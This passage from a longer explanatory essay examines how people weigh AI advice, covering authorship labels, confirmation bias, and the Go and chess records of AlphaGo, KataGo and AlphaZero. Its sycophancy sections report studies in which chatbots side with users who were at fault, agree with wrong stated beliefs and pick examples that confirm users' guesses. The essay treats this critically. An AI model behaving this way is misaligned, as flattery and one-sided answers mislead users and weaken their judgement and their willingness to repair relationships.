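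The label still had some effect. In the first experiment, the researchers excluded 288 of the 931 participants because they could not correctly recall what they had read about the author. In the second, with 500 participants, the researchers repeated the label on every page and added an icon. Participants then rated the quality of advice labelled as human at 3.91 and advice labelled as AI at 3.60. This gap of about 0.3 points was roughly half the effect of who actually wrote the advice.

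Participants also gave advice labeled as AI-written lower ratings for whether its author seemed to have felt or lived through something similar. This is hardly a bias, because who wrote the advice is directly relevant to whether the author has had such an experience, in a way that it isn't to whether the advice is good.

Todasco and Cesare (2026), in *Know Your Author*, found that labelling a very short story as human or AI had no reliable effect on how 254 people rated it, though the sample was too small to detect a slight effect. People typically estimated that the story had taken 148 minutes to write if it was labelled as human and 6 minutes if it was labelled as AI, and those who guessed a longer time also tended to enjoy it more. Participants with a favourable view of AI were more willing to recommend the stories labelled as AI, so opposite reactions from different readers can cancel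 out in an average.

### Why the results differ

Labels had the largest effect in Nahar's experiment, where everything needed to spot a fallacy was on the page. This is surprising, because one would expect labels to matter least where readers can check the quality for themselves. But being able to check an argument helps only readers who do it, and a human label seems to have made people less inclined to. Readers of relationship advice or fiction don't have to search for a hidden error and can respond to how the text strikes them, so a label has less influence on their judgment.

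Expectations about the task also matter. MIT Sloan's *Why our minds sometimes say no* reports that a meta-analysis of 163 studies found that people prefer AI only when they consider it more capable than humans and the task doesn't call for personal treatment. This fits the finding that financial advice in the AI style seemed less suited to the person's situation. It fits less well with the results for relationship advice, which is very personal. But those participants had the finished text in front of them, and a general preference for human advisers may matter less once people have read what each adviser wrote.

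### What hiding the source gains and loses

Hiding the source most clearly helps people judge reasoning. In Nahar's study, the group that saw no label rated sound comments 1.47 points higher than fallacious ones, more than three times the gap in the group that saw the comments labelled as human-written.

However, readers dislike not being told the source. When Nahar's 505 participants ranked five kinds of source, 461 put "no disclosure" last and two put it first. Many found undisclosed sources suspicious or thought that nobody was accountable for them. This dislike may partly come from a habit of finding labels comforting, since the labels they liked best were the ones that misled them.

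But hiding the source also discards evidence. In the earlier example, a reader who catches half of all fallacies and finds none should put the chance of a flaw at 11% for one source and 25% for the other. If the reader doesn't know which source wrote the argument and both are equally likely, the figure is about 18%. That makes the reader too suspicious of the better source and too trusting of the worse one. The loss is greater for factual claims that the reader can't check at all.

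Labelling only some texts can also mislead. *EEG and Eye-Tracking Evidence* describes studies in which putting warnings on some disputed content made items without a warning seem more credible, even after participants had learned how the labelling worked. If honest publishers label their AI-written articles and dishonest publishers don't, readers may trust the dishonest publishers more. Someone with a weak argument would gain even more by falsely labelling it as human-written.

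Removing a label does not always hide the source. Some of Nahar's participants guessed at authorship from spelling mistakes, emotional language or a polished style, and some doubted the label they had seen. They did not agree on the clues, and some took poor logic as a sign of a human author. People who ask a chatbot a question already know where the answer came from, so they would need someone else to mix it with other answers to judge it blind.

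Readers can keep much of the benefit of both approaches by judging the reasoning without the "human" or "AI" label and considering the label when they assess factual claims. But "AI" is a poor description of a source, because it covers both a screening tool with years of scored results and a chatbot that nobody has tested on the question. A more informative label would name the system and give its record on similar questions.

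## Judging advice by whether it agrees with us

Readers who can't tell whether a human or an AI wrote an argument can still judge it by whether they like its conclusion. Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, trust or remember what supports a view one already holds. Belief bias is the tendency to accept a bad argument for a conclusion one likes or already believes. Many people accept the argument "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers." The same argument about dogs is obviously bad, since dogs need water but aren't flowers.

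### From the question to the memory of the answer

*What's the Difference?* (Röthlingshöfer, Löffler and colleagues, 2026) summarises a review by the psychologist Raymond Nickerson, who found confirmation bias in how people search for, interpret and remember evidence. He considered it largely unintentional. All three forms can affect a single conversation with a chatbot.

Someone who believes that coffee is bad for them might ask, "What are the health risks of caffeine?" Even an accurate answer will list risks and leave out benefits, because the person asked only about risks. Batista and Griffiths (2026), in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, cite research in which people typed similarly narrow terms into search engines, instead of broader ones like "caffeine health effects", and did not notice that they had narrowed the search. A leading question can bias the answer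 further. If someone asks a chatbot whether films are getting longer, "or is it just me?", it will probably agree, and it will probably also agree with someone who asks whether films are getting shorter.

The psychologist Peter Wason demonstrated the same habit in 1960. He told people that the numbers 2-4-6 followed a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other sets of three. Someone who suspected "even numbers rising by two" would typically try 8-10-12, learn that it fitted, and grow more confident. But the rule was "increasing numbers", which 8-10-12 also fits. Only a set that broke their guess, such as 1-2-3, could have shown them that it was too narrow. Looking for examples that fit a guess is often an efficient way to test it, but it misleads when the truth is broader than the guess.

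The coffee sceptic may read "caffeine can raise blood pressure in some people" in the AI's answer as support for their view, although it is little evidence of how caffeine affects them. A week later they may remember the warning but forget that it applies only to some people.

Belief bias affects which parts of an AI's answer people check. Suppose a chatbot gives someone 100 arguments for their view and 100 against it over time, and 30 in each group contain an error. The person looks for errors only in the arguments against their view, finds 15 of the 30, and correctly rejects those arguments. But they have accepted all 100 arguments for their view and only 85 against it, although each group had 70 sound ones.

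### When contradiction counts against the adviser

People who check unwelcome arguments more closely have a good defence. An argument for a false conclusion must contain an invalid step or a false premise, so anyone with good reason to think the conclusion is false also has good reason to expect an error. Similarly, an adviser who contradicts a well-founded view is somewhat more likely than usual to be wrong.

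The defence applies to improbable conclusions, and an unwelcome conclusion can still be probable. A smoker may wish that cigarettes were harmless, but that wish is no reason to expect more errors in the arguments that cigarettes cause cancer.

Suppose someone has good grounds for their view, and is right in 80% of the cases in which their grounds are this good. Suppose also that a system is right on 90% of yes-or-no questions like this one, and that their errors are independent. Only the person is right in 0.80 × 0.10 = 8% of cases, and only the system is right in 0.20 × 0.90 = 18%. So when they disagree, the system is right 18 times out of 26, or 69% of the time. The disagreement lowers the chance that the system is right from 90% to 69%, in line with the defence, but the person should still switch to the system's answer.

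If the person now keeps their own answer because 80% is more than 69%, as many people would, they count the same evidence twice. The system's figure fell to 69% only because the person's reasons for that answer had already counted against it. The table shows what happens to the person's confidence if they keep treating the lowered figure as the system's accuracy and repeating the calculation.

| How often the person's grounds count | Resulting chance that the person is right |
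| --- | --- |
| Not at all | 10% |
| Once (correct) | 31% |
| Twice | 64% |
| Three times | 88% |

By counting their grounds often enough, people can dismiss almost any adviser while believing that they have taken its record into account.

The defence is stronger when nobody knows how good the system is. Suppose it is equally likely to be right 90% of the time or no better than a coin toss. The better kind of system would contradict this person in 26% of cases, while the coin-toss kind would do so in 50%. After a contradiction, the chance that the system is the better kind falls from 50% to 34%, and the person has a 63% chance of being right. They should keep their answer and also trust the system less. On an unrelated question, they can fairly start from the 34% figure. But if they ask about the same issue again, they can't use their new distrust as another reason to dismiss the reply, because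 that distrust came from the grounds they are already relying on.

Under Christensen's independence principle, the 80% must come from how often the person has been right when they had similar grounds, not from how convincing their reasoning feels now.

The calculation also needs adjusting if the system already has the person's evidence. Someone may be confident because of a well-known study that the system has learned from too. They need to know how often the system is right when it disagrees with such a study, which may be quite different from its overall accuracy of 90%.

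### What people do when an AI system contradicts them

Röthlingshöfer and colleagues tested how 81 people responded when advice on self-diagnosis agreed with them or contradicted them. Each participant read eight short descriptions of a patient's symptoms, chose one of three diagnoses and rated their confidence from 1 to 7. They then heard a recommendation, which they believed came from an AI system, and decided again. The researchers had written the recommendations in advance so that half agreed with the participant's first choice and half contradicted it.

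| | The advice agreed | The advice contradicted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Participants changed their diagnosis | 1.2% of cases | 45.7% of cases |
| Average change in confidence | +0.96 | −0.09 |
| Average time to the final decision | 2.7 seconds | 6.0 seconds |

Whether the voice sounded human or mechanical made no measurable difference.

People changed their diagnosis almost half the time, so they were not ignoring contradiction. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues acknowledge that automation bias alone could explain the changes, since people who simply obeyed the system would also change their answers only when it disagreed. They base their case for confirmation bias mainly on confidence, arguing that someone equally sensitive to both kinds of evidence would lose about as much confidence when the system disagreed as they gained when it agreed.

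That isn't so when people can switch diagnoses. Suppose someone is 60% sure of one of three diagnoses and finds the other two equally likely. They then consult a system that is right 80% of the time and otherwise names either wrong diagnosis equally often. If it agrees, they should become 92% sure. If it disagrees, they should adopt its diagnosis and be 67% sure of that. An unbiased person's confidence would rise a lot after agreement and only a little after contradiction. In the experiment, participants who switched were 0.24 points more confident in the new diagnosis than they had been in the old one, which fits this well.

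Participants who kept their diagnosis despite the contradiction lost 0.36 points of confidence. The averages don't show whether they should have lost more, because that depends on how accurate they thought the system was. Another experiment that Röthlingshöfer and colleagues cite is harder to explain without bias. Participants could adjust a wager on their answer after seeing a partner's judgement, and they took into account how strongly the partner agreed with them but not how strongly the partner disagreed.

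Deciding faster after agreement can also be sensible. In the earlier 70/90 example, the person and the system are right in 95% of the cases where they agree, so checking time is better spent on the cases where they disagree. But agreement can also reinforce a mistake. Röthlingshöfer and colleagues describe a study in which this happened to pathologists who had misjudged the percentage of tumour cells in a sample and then saw a matching estimate from an AI system.

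The self-diagnosis experiment can't show whether agreement or contradiction led people to better answers, because the researchers, who are not doctors, did not judge which diagnoses were correct. Most participants were under 35, and none were judging their own symptoms.

### When people choose an adviser who recommends the opposite

Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) found in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* that people often choose an adviser who recommended the opposite of what they favoured, which suggests that they want more than agreement. The researchers used a questionnaire to measure what 121 people in the United States and Britain valued, and then showed them eight everyday dilemmas. In one, the person must choose between a close friend's birthday party and preparing for a presentation at work.

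Three AI advisers replied to each dilemma. For a participant who valued caring for others above achievement, the first adviser recommended going to the party because it would show care for the friend. The second also recommended going, but to strengthen one's reputation. The third recommended staying at home, on the grounds that caring for a friend in the long run means not overextending oneself. Participants chose which adviser they would want to ask about a similar decision.

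| Adviser | Share of choices |
| --- | --- |
| Recommends what the person's values favour, for reasons they share | 31% |
| Recommends what the person's values favour, for other reasons | 29% |
| Recommends the opposite, for reasons they share | 40% |

Park and colleagues suggest that people seeking advice may welcome an alternative if it appeals to values they hold. This is reasonable, and it is hard to reconcile the idea that people only want agreement with the 40% of choices that went to the adviser recommending the other option. But the other two advisers both recommended the option that the participant's values favoured, and together they received 60% of the choices. Anyone who wanted to hear the case for the other option had only one adviser to pick. Shared reasons also made almost no difference to how often participants chose each of the two advisers who agreed. Adding a fourth adviser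 who recommended the opposite for reasons the participant did not share would have shown whether shared reasons made the opposite advice more attractive.

"Opposite" also means opposite to what the questionnaire predicted. Someone who values caring for others may still have wanted to stay at home and prepare, in which case the third adviser was the one who agreed with them.

The preference weakened when participants considered using the same advisers for new tasks, and they no longer reliably favored any one of them. Participants refused all three in 12% of cases when the adviser would only be consulted, and in 38% when it would act for them. People may be more open to a contrary opinion when they are free to ignore it.

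### Agreement that the system supplies

Sycophancy is an AI system's tendency to tell users what they already believe or want to hear. It adds to users' confirmation bias and is partly caused by it, because developers train chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, and people tend to rate agreeable answers more highly. Batista and Griffiths mention other possible causes, such as a model treating a stated opinion as a request for supporting examples.

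They also cite an experiment in which users' messages included a statement such as "I believe the answer is X." When X was wrong, models from seven families agreed with it 63.7% of the time on average. Agreement from such a system is weak evidence. Suppose it always agrees with users who are right and agrees with 63.7% of those who are wrong. If someone has a 70% chance of being right, its agreement should raise their confidence to only 79%, compared with 95% for the independent system. Its disagreement deserves more attention because it goes against the system's usual tendency.

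Batista and Griffiths show that sycophancy can mislead even an unbiased user. Suppose someone thinks a hidden rule is equally likely to be "any even numbers" or "even numbers rising by two", and 1 in 20 randomly chosen sets of three even numbers rises by two. If a chatbot draws an example at random from those that fit the true rule and produces 8-10-12, the person should become 95% sure of the narrower rule. But if the person has guessed the narrower rule and the chatbot picks examples to match that guess, it would produce something like 8-10-12 under either rule, so their confidence should stay at 50%. A person who doesn't know how the chatbot picks its examples counts their own guess as new evidence each time. Batista and Griffiths prove that such users get no closer to the truth on average, while each becomes surer of whatever they guessed first.

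They tested this with 557 people and a version of Wason's task in which the rule was "all three numbers must be even". In each of three rounds, participants saw a set of numbers, guessed the rule and rated their confidence from 0 to 100. After the first round, the chatbot, which ran on GPT-5.1, supplied the numbers.

| How the chatbot chose the numbers | Found the rule | Average change in confidence |
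| --- | --- | --- |
| At random from even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |
| To contradict the participant's guess | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| To fit the participant's guess | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| With no special instructions | 5.9% | +5.4 |

The ordinary chatbot thus had much the same effect as one instructed to confirm every guess. It could have this effect without showing participants anything false, since an example can fit both their guess and the true rule. A fifth group used a chatbot told to make them feel intelligent and correct, and 11.8% of them found the rule. So the choice of examples probably did more harm than flattery did. The game was abstract and participants had nothing at stake, so the effect may be weaker or stronger on questions they care about.

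Sycophancy also affects how people judge their own conduct. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, a paper in *Science*, first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. On average, the models did so 49% more often than people did. The researchers also took 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum on which people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They chose only posts whose authors the forum had judged to be at fault, and the models sided with the author in 51% of cases. (The models included GPT-4o and others of its generation, so current systems may behave differently.)

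An answer can be sycophantic even if it contradicts the user. Cheng and colleagues give the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and receives the reply "You did what's right for you."

They then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. In the first two, participants imagined themselves in a conflict where the forum had judged their side to be wrong, and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much higher or lower participants scored, on scales from 1 to 7, if the AI endorsed their behaviour instead of criticising it.

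| | First experiment (804 people) | Second experiment (801) | Live chat (800) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Belief that they were in the right | +2.04 | +1.53 | +1.04 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.45 | −1.03 | −0.49 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 75% of those who had received criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had received endorsement. A warmer, more human tone did not change the effect on their judgement. Neither did telling them that a human had written the reply, although they trusted the supposed human more.

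The experiments compare endorsement with criticism and have no neutral condition, because participants often took even "neutral" replies as approval. Some of the difference may therefore come from criticism making people doubt themselves rather than endorsement making them surer. In the live chats, nobody established who had been at fault, so some participants may have been correct to think they were in the right. "Dependence" is also a strong word for the evidence. Participants said they were about 13% more likely to return to the agreeable AI with similar questions, but the researchers did not check whether they did.

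Participants often called the sycophantic AI "objective", "fair" or "honest". In the second experiment, those who considered the adviser more objective were also more affected by its endorsement.

Rathje, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence*, directly tested whether people judge a chatbot's bias by whether it agrees with them. Their three experiments had 3,285 participants in total. Hedrih (2026) describes the design in *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people's perceptions that they are "better than average"*. In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans each had a short conversation with GPT-4o. Some discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their views, some with one instructed to question them, and some with one given no special instructions. A control group talked about cats and dogs. The second experiment, with 1,019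 people, used GPT-5 and covered abortion, immigration and universal healthcare.

Participants saw the validating chatbot as unbiased and the questioning one as highly biased. They were partly right about the questioning chatbot, since the researchers had instructed it to challenge them whatever they believed, but they missed that the validating one was just as one-sided. The bias blind spot makes this mistake easy, because when a chatbot repeats people's opinions, it seems to them to be describing the facts.

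Conversations with the validating chatbot also made participants' attitudes more extreme and more certain. The third experiment, with 1,183 people and three AI models, separated the effect of the chatbots' facts from the effect of their validation. One-sided facts accounted for the change in attitudes, while validation accounted for how much people enjoyed the conversation. A user who has learned to distrust praise may therefore still be misled by a polite, factual answer that leaves out half the evidence. Such an answer can seem fair, so it would be more informative to know whether someone with the opposite opinion would have received the same facts.

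## Strategies that look wrong to human experts

Some AI advice contradicts what a whole profession teaches. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by DeepMind, played a five-game match against Lee Sedol, one of the world's strongest Go players. In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19-by-19 grid, and each tries to surround more territory than the other. On the 37th move of the second game, AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, diagonally next to an opposing stone, a move called a "shoulder hit".

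*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) quotes an interview in which David Silver, who led the AlphaGo project, recalls how Go players reacted to one of its moves. Players learn from a young age to play shoulder hits only on the third or fourth line. When AlphaGo played one on a different line, they were so shocked that they suspected the person placing its stones had made a mistake. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one. Silver says players now consider the move reasonable.

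*Hybrid social learning in human-algorithm cultural transmission* reports that AlphaGo had estimated a 1 in 10,000 chance that a human would play move 37. *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity* describes a similar episode in chess in 1997. The computer Deep Blue played one game so well that Garry Kasparov accused its makers of cheating, and he maintained the charge for nearly 20 years.

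### Why a good move can look like a mistake

When a human player breaks a basic rule, the best explanation is usually a mistake. Experts learn this from thousands of games between humans, but the lesson doesn't apply to a player who rarely makes mistakes. Suppose that 80% of bad moves and 5% of good moves look wrong to an expert. The table shows how often a move that looks wrong to this expert really is bad.

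| Who played the move | Share of their moves that are bad | Chance that a move that looks wrong is bad |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A student | 20% | 80% |
| A professional | 5% | 46% |
| A very strong program | 1% | 14% |

The expert is equally good at spotting bad moves in all three cases, but most of the program's moves that the expert flags are good. A program that has developed its own style will cause even more false alarms. If 10% of its good moves look wrong, the share of flagged moves that are actually bad falls from 14% to about 7%.

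The last row applies only if people have good evidence that the program seldom errs. By move 37, AlphaGo had beaten only the European champion in private and Lee once in public, so it was reasonable to suspect a mistake. In the fourth game, AlphaGo did answer an unexpected move by Lee with several odd-looking moves that were bad, and it lost. But a spectator who concluded from move 37 itself that AlphaGo was a weak player would have broken Christensen's independence principle, because that conclusion relies on the rule about shoulder hits, which the move called into question.

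### Bias against new ideas

People may also rate an idea lower just because it is new. In two experiments reported in *The Bias Against Creativity* (2012), Mueller, Melwani and Goncalo made some participants feel uncertain. These participants showed a bias against creative ideas compared with practical ones, and the bias made them worse at recognising a creative idea. People can have this bias even if they say they want creativity. Someone who asks an AI system for advice is often already uncertain, which may make them less open to a strange recommendation.

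Experts show a similar pattern. Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues ran a research grant competition at a leading university and randomly assigned evaluators to proposals, producing 2,130 evaluator-proposal pairs. They report in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier* (2016) that evaluators gave lower scores to highly novel proposals. Evaluators also gave lower scores to proposals close to their own field, perhaps because they could see more of the flaws.

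Lower scores for novel proposals aren't necessarily a mistake, since unusual projects may fail more often. To find out, someone would have to carry out the rejected projects as well as the accepted ones. The game of Go makes the question easier to study, because a superhuman program can score every move, including those that players dismissed.

### Seventy-one years of professional Go

Shin, Kim and colleagues, in *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty* (2023), scored more than 5.8 million moves that professional Go players made between 1950 and 2021. They used KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. For each position, KataGo chose a move and estimated the chance of winning after that move and after the professional's. The quality score is 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo's move gives a 55% chance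 of winning and the professional's gives 52%, the professional's move scores 97.

Shin and colleagues measured a game's novelty by finding the first move that created a sequence not played in any earlier game in their records. They looked at the first 60 moves and subtracted that move's number from 60, so an earlier new move gave a higher score. A game whose first new sequence came at move 10 scored 50.

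Quality changed little for 66 years, then rose clearly after 2016–17, when programs first surpassed the best humans. Novelty had been falling, as one would expect when the stock of recorded games grows, but it also rose sharply after AlphaGo. Shin and colleagues then compared the quality of novel moves with all other moves, controlling for who played each move and how far into the game it came. The table gives the results in percentage points of winning chance, relative to other moves before superhuman AI.

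| | Before superhuman AI | After | Improvement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Novel moves | −0.61 | +0.50 | 1.11 |
| Other moves | 0 | +0.60 | 0.60 |

Novel moves improved more than other moves, but they started out 0.61 points worse and were still 0.09 points worse at the end. Scientific American's *AI's Victories in Go Inspire Better Human Game Playing* reports that after 2016–17 novel moves did more for the quality of play than known ones, which confuses greater improvement with higher quality.

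Professionals who distrusted new moves before 2016 were therefore right on average. But humans invented those moves, so their record is weak evidence about a new move that a much stronger program recommends. The penalty may have shrunk because players could now test ideas on a program at home and discard the bad ones.

The paper's title suggests that novelty caused the improvement, which is harder to establish. By this definition, at most one of the 60 moves that the researchers examined in each game is novel, so even an improvement of 1.11 points on that move accounts for only about 3% of the total gain. The "other" moves also include every move after the novel one, and these continue a sequence that nobody has played before. Leaving known sequences early may have led to better play later, but the comparison doesn't show this, and Shin and colleagues leave the question of cause open.

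Professionals' first ten moves seem to have improved slightly in the 1980s and then got worse again. Shin and colleagues speculate that players found better openings, did not fully appreciate them and gave them up, which would be a case of experts rejecting good strategies.

### Learning or memorising

Players could have improved simply by memorising the program's moves, and Shin and colleagues tested this in five ways:

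- They removed the roughly 40% of human moves that matched KataGo's choice. The remaining moves had still improved.
- They looked at later stages of the game. By move 21, 99% of games have reached a sequence that nobody has played before, so players can't have memorised the right reply. Moves 21 to 50 still improved.
- They looked at replies to an opponent who had just departed from KataGo's preferred sequence. These improved too.
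- They measured novelty using only novel moves that differed from KataGo's choice, and it still rose.
- They added 600,000 moves from games that a program played against itself to the records, dated just before AlphaGo's victory, so that copying them would no longer count as novel. The rise in novelty hardly changed.

Together, these tests make pure memorisation unlikely, but they don't rule out copying entirely. A position often has several moves of almost equal value, so a human move that differs from KataGo's top-ranked move may be its second-ranked one, or the top-ranked move of another program the player studied. The second and third tests mostly avoid this problem, since nobody can look up a reply to a position that has never occurred. More recent evidence also suggests that players learned something general. *AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (2026) measures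 how strongly different parts of the board depend on each other, and finds that professionals now sustain more complicated positions than their predecessors did.

### What a before-and-after comparison leaves open

Shin and colleagues had no comparison group of professionals without AI, because the programs reached almost everyone at about the same time. They compared players with their own earlier play, so the arrival of stronger newcomers can't explain the improvement. But anything else that changed for all players around 2017 could have produced the same pattern. The 66 years of nearly constant quality before then make a coincidence less likely.

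*Computers and chess masters* reports that Korean professionals doing army service, who had no access to the new programs, did not improve significantly, while their peers with access did. The soldiers are the closest thing to a control group, and the comparison supports the idea that AI caused the improvement. But soldiers probably also have less time to practise, so the lack of AI may not be the only reason they didn't improve.

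The timing of players' improvement is another clue. AlphaGo beat Lee in March 2016, but DeepMind did not release the program, and the first strong public one came out in early 2017. *Computers and chess masters* reports that the quality of professional moves stayed fairly stable until then. It rose by more than half a percentage point within a year and by about two points within two years, with younger players improving more. *Measuring Human Adaptation to AI in Decision Making* (2020) separates the same two periods because players could at first only study AlphaGo's moves, but could later set up any position and see what a program would do.

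This difference probably matters outside Go too. A player who thinks a strange move is a mistake can play the reply that should punish it and see how the program responds. If the reply fails, the player learns why the move works, which they may never see by looking at the move alone.

### New chess ideas from AlphaZero

Go players learned from AI systems by studying their moves. Researchers have also looked inside AI systems for the ideas behind such moves and tried to teach them to people. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) did this in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* with AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They published a revised version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

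AlphaZero represents each position as a long list of numbers inside its neural network. Schut and colleagues assumed that a chess concept corresponds to a direction in the space of these numbers, which they write as a vector v. To find such directions, they took positions in which two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. They then compared the line of play AlphaZero preferred with lines it had considered and rejected. If p_t and q_t are the network's numbers at step t of the preferred line and a rejected line, the method solves this problem:

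minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·p_t ≥ v·q_t at every step t

The product v·p_t measures how strongly the concept is present, so the condition requires the concept to be at least as strong in the preferred line as in the rejected one. For plans that work by avoiding something, the inequality is reversed. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the absolute values of v's entries, sets most of them to zero, which keeps the concept simple.

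The method produces many vectors, including familiar concepts and quirks of single positions, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters. The first tested whether a concept could be taught to another AI system. They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the final version's move in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions, and tested it on others. This filter removed 97.6% of the candidates.

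The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers took 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and as many from human games, and worked out the main directions in which the network's numbers varied in each set. They kept a concept only if a combination of directions from AlphaZero's games reproduced its vector more accurately than one using the same number of directions from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates. "Novel" here means more typical of AlphaZero's games than of human games, so a human may still have had the idea.

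One of the surviving concepts involves giving up the queen. Chess players learn to value the queen at 9 points and a knight and a bishop together at 6, so exchanging the queen for those two pieces looks like a blunder. In one position, AlphaZero first provokes Black into moving a pawn in front of the king and then makes this exchange. The point values are usually a sound guide, but here White stands better because the pawn has moved, a detail that is easy to miss. Without that pawn move, the same sacrifice loses.

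### Teaching the ideas to grandmasters

Four grandmasters, including the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, took part in the teaching experiment. In the first phase, each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines but no explanation in words. In the third, they solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. The researchers counted a move as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

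| Grandmaster | Before seeing AlphaZero's lines | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

(The preprint gives the last figure as 44%, which would be 7 of 16.) All four players improved, and together they went from 25% to 47%. Taken alone, only the first player's gain is too large to easily explain by luck. Results improved on 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on 3 and got worse on 2.

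Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error of 0.12. That standard error looks too small, since whole-number changes with this spread imply at least 0.3. Even so, luck alone is unlikely to explain the total gain.

The grandmasters may have improved without learning the concepts, though. They may simply have learned that the answer would be a strange move and started looking for one. No grandmaster solved both sets of puzzles without seeing AlphaZero's lines, and none studied lines from unrelated positions instead. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this problem, but reply that players at this level search for unusual ideas anyway. They did make such a comparison when they taught the earlier version of AlphaZero, which improved much less when trained on randomly chosen positions. The human results would be much easier to interpret if a few grandmasters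 had also studied random positions.

Scoring players by whether they matched AlphaZero's moves creates another problem. It gave no credit for a different move of equal strength, but full credit for guessing what AlphaZero would play without understanding why. AlphaZero is much stronger than any grandmaster, so its choices are a reasonable guide, but a second strong program could have checked whether the players' own moves were worse.

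In the third phase, grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their comments and then chose another. Schut and colleagues suggest that the grandmasters had learned the concept but trusted familiar strategies more. If so, they resemble the participants in Zonca's experiments, who knew that an adviser was better and still gave the advice too little weight. But a grandmaster who lists several candidate moves will sometimes include AlphaZero's by chance. We would need to know how often this happened before the players had seen AlphaZero's lines to separate the two explanations.

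The players may also have had good reasons to choose differently. AlphaZero looks for the best move against a perfect opponent and never gets tired. Humans have limited time and energy, so they often prefer a slightly weaker move that is easier to follow up correctly. Someone who copies the first step of a complicated plan but can't continue it may do worse than someone who follows a simpler one. The same could happen to a manager who adopts a chatbot's negotiating strategy and doesn't know how to respond when the other side does something unexpected.

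### When everyone learns from the same system

A strategy that helps each person who adopts it can still make a whole field more uniform. In *The dual edges of AI*, Choi, Kang and colleagues (2025) examined standard corner openings (the first eight alternating moves in a corner) in professional Go games from 2003 to 2021. For about 15 years, the four most popular patterns made up 8–13% of those played. After the first strong program became public, their share rose to as much as 37%. One pattern that professionals had almost never used reached 18.7%.

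By another of their measures, the chance that two randomly chosen games used the same pattern rose from about 0.5% to 5%. The best players converged most. In 2021, the ten most common patterns made up 66.8% of those used by the top tenth of players, compared with 52.6% for the bottom tenth. Choi and colleagues suggest that stronger players are better at understanding unexplained moves.

This finding and the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues found can both be true, because Choi's group looked at a single corner, while Shin's followed the order of moves on the whole board. Professionals can all play the same new pattern in one corner and still depart from known whole-board sequences early in the game by playing differently elsewhere.

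It is less certain how much AI caused the convergence. The review *Collective creativity in hybrid societies* (2026) argues that superhuman AI looks like a modest, short-lived disruption compared with four centuries of recorded Go. Opening diversity peaked in the early 1980s, then declined as players shifted from many small groups to a few large ones. That shift began before AI. Choi and colleagues' figures show a sudden change after 2017, after years of stability, so AI probably did affect corner patterns. But it need not explain the longer decline, and Choi and colleagues also had no comparison group.

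Less variety isn't a loss if the patterns players abandoned were worse, but there is a danger that everyone comes to share the system's mistakes. After losing to a version of AlphaGo in 2017, the world's top-ranked player, Ke Jie, said that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later, a new version, AlphaGo Zero, won 89 of 100 games against the version that had beaten him. Anyone who had assumed the earlier version's moves were always right would have copied its errors along with its discoveries. If every professional learns from the same program, asking a second professional no longer provides an independent check.

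### Fields without a quick score

Go players had unusually clear reasons to trust the programs. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has ever been rated above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero reached 5,185. Under the standard rating formula, a human rated 3,900 could expect to win about one game in 1,600 against it. A game ends within hours or days, and both sides agree on who won. In most other fields, a strategy takes months or years to succeed or fail, and people may still disagree about whether it worked.

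Research is one such field, except for proofs that a computer can check. In an earlier study by Si, Yang and Hashimoto, experts in language technology rated research ideas from a language model as more novel than ideas from human researchers. *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (Si, Hashimoto and Yang, 2025) tested how such ideas worked out. Each of 43 researchers was randomly assigned an idea from either a human expert or a language model, spent more than 100 hours carrying it out, and wrote a short paper about the results. Reviewers who didn't know where the ideas came from then scored the papers.

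Scores for the AI system's ideas fell significantly more than scores for the human ideas on novelty, excitement, effectiveness and overall quality. The AI system's ideas lost their earlier lead, and the human ideas scored higher on many measures.

These reviewers seem to have overrated the AI system's ideas, the opposite mistake to that of the Go players who took move 37 for an error. The experiment was small and limited to one field, and the ideas came from a 2024 model, so newer systems may do better. But the experiment measured how good an idea looks separately from how well it works, which the grant competition could not do.

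When experts are poor at predicting what will work, an expert's impression of an idea is weak evidence of whether it is good. Suppose that 60% of a system's research ideas are bad, and that 50% of the bad ideas and 30% of the good ones look wrong to an expert. The chance that an idea is bad rises from 60% to 71% if it looks wrong, and falls from 60% to 52% if it looks right. To learn much more, the expert would have to try the idea or find someone who has tried similar ones.

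## How people come to accept too much

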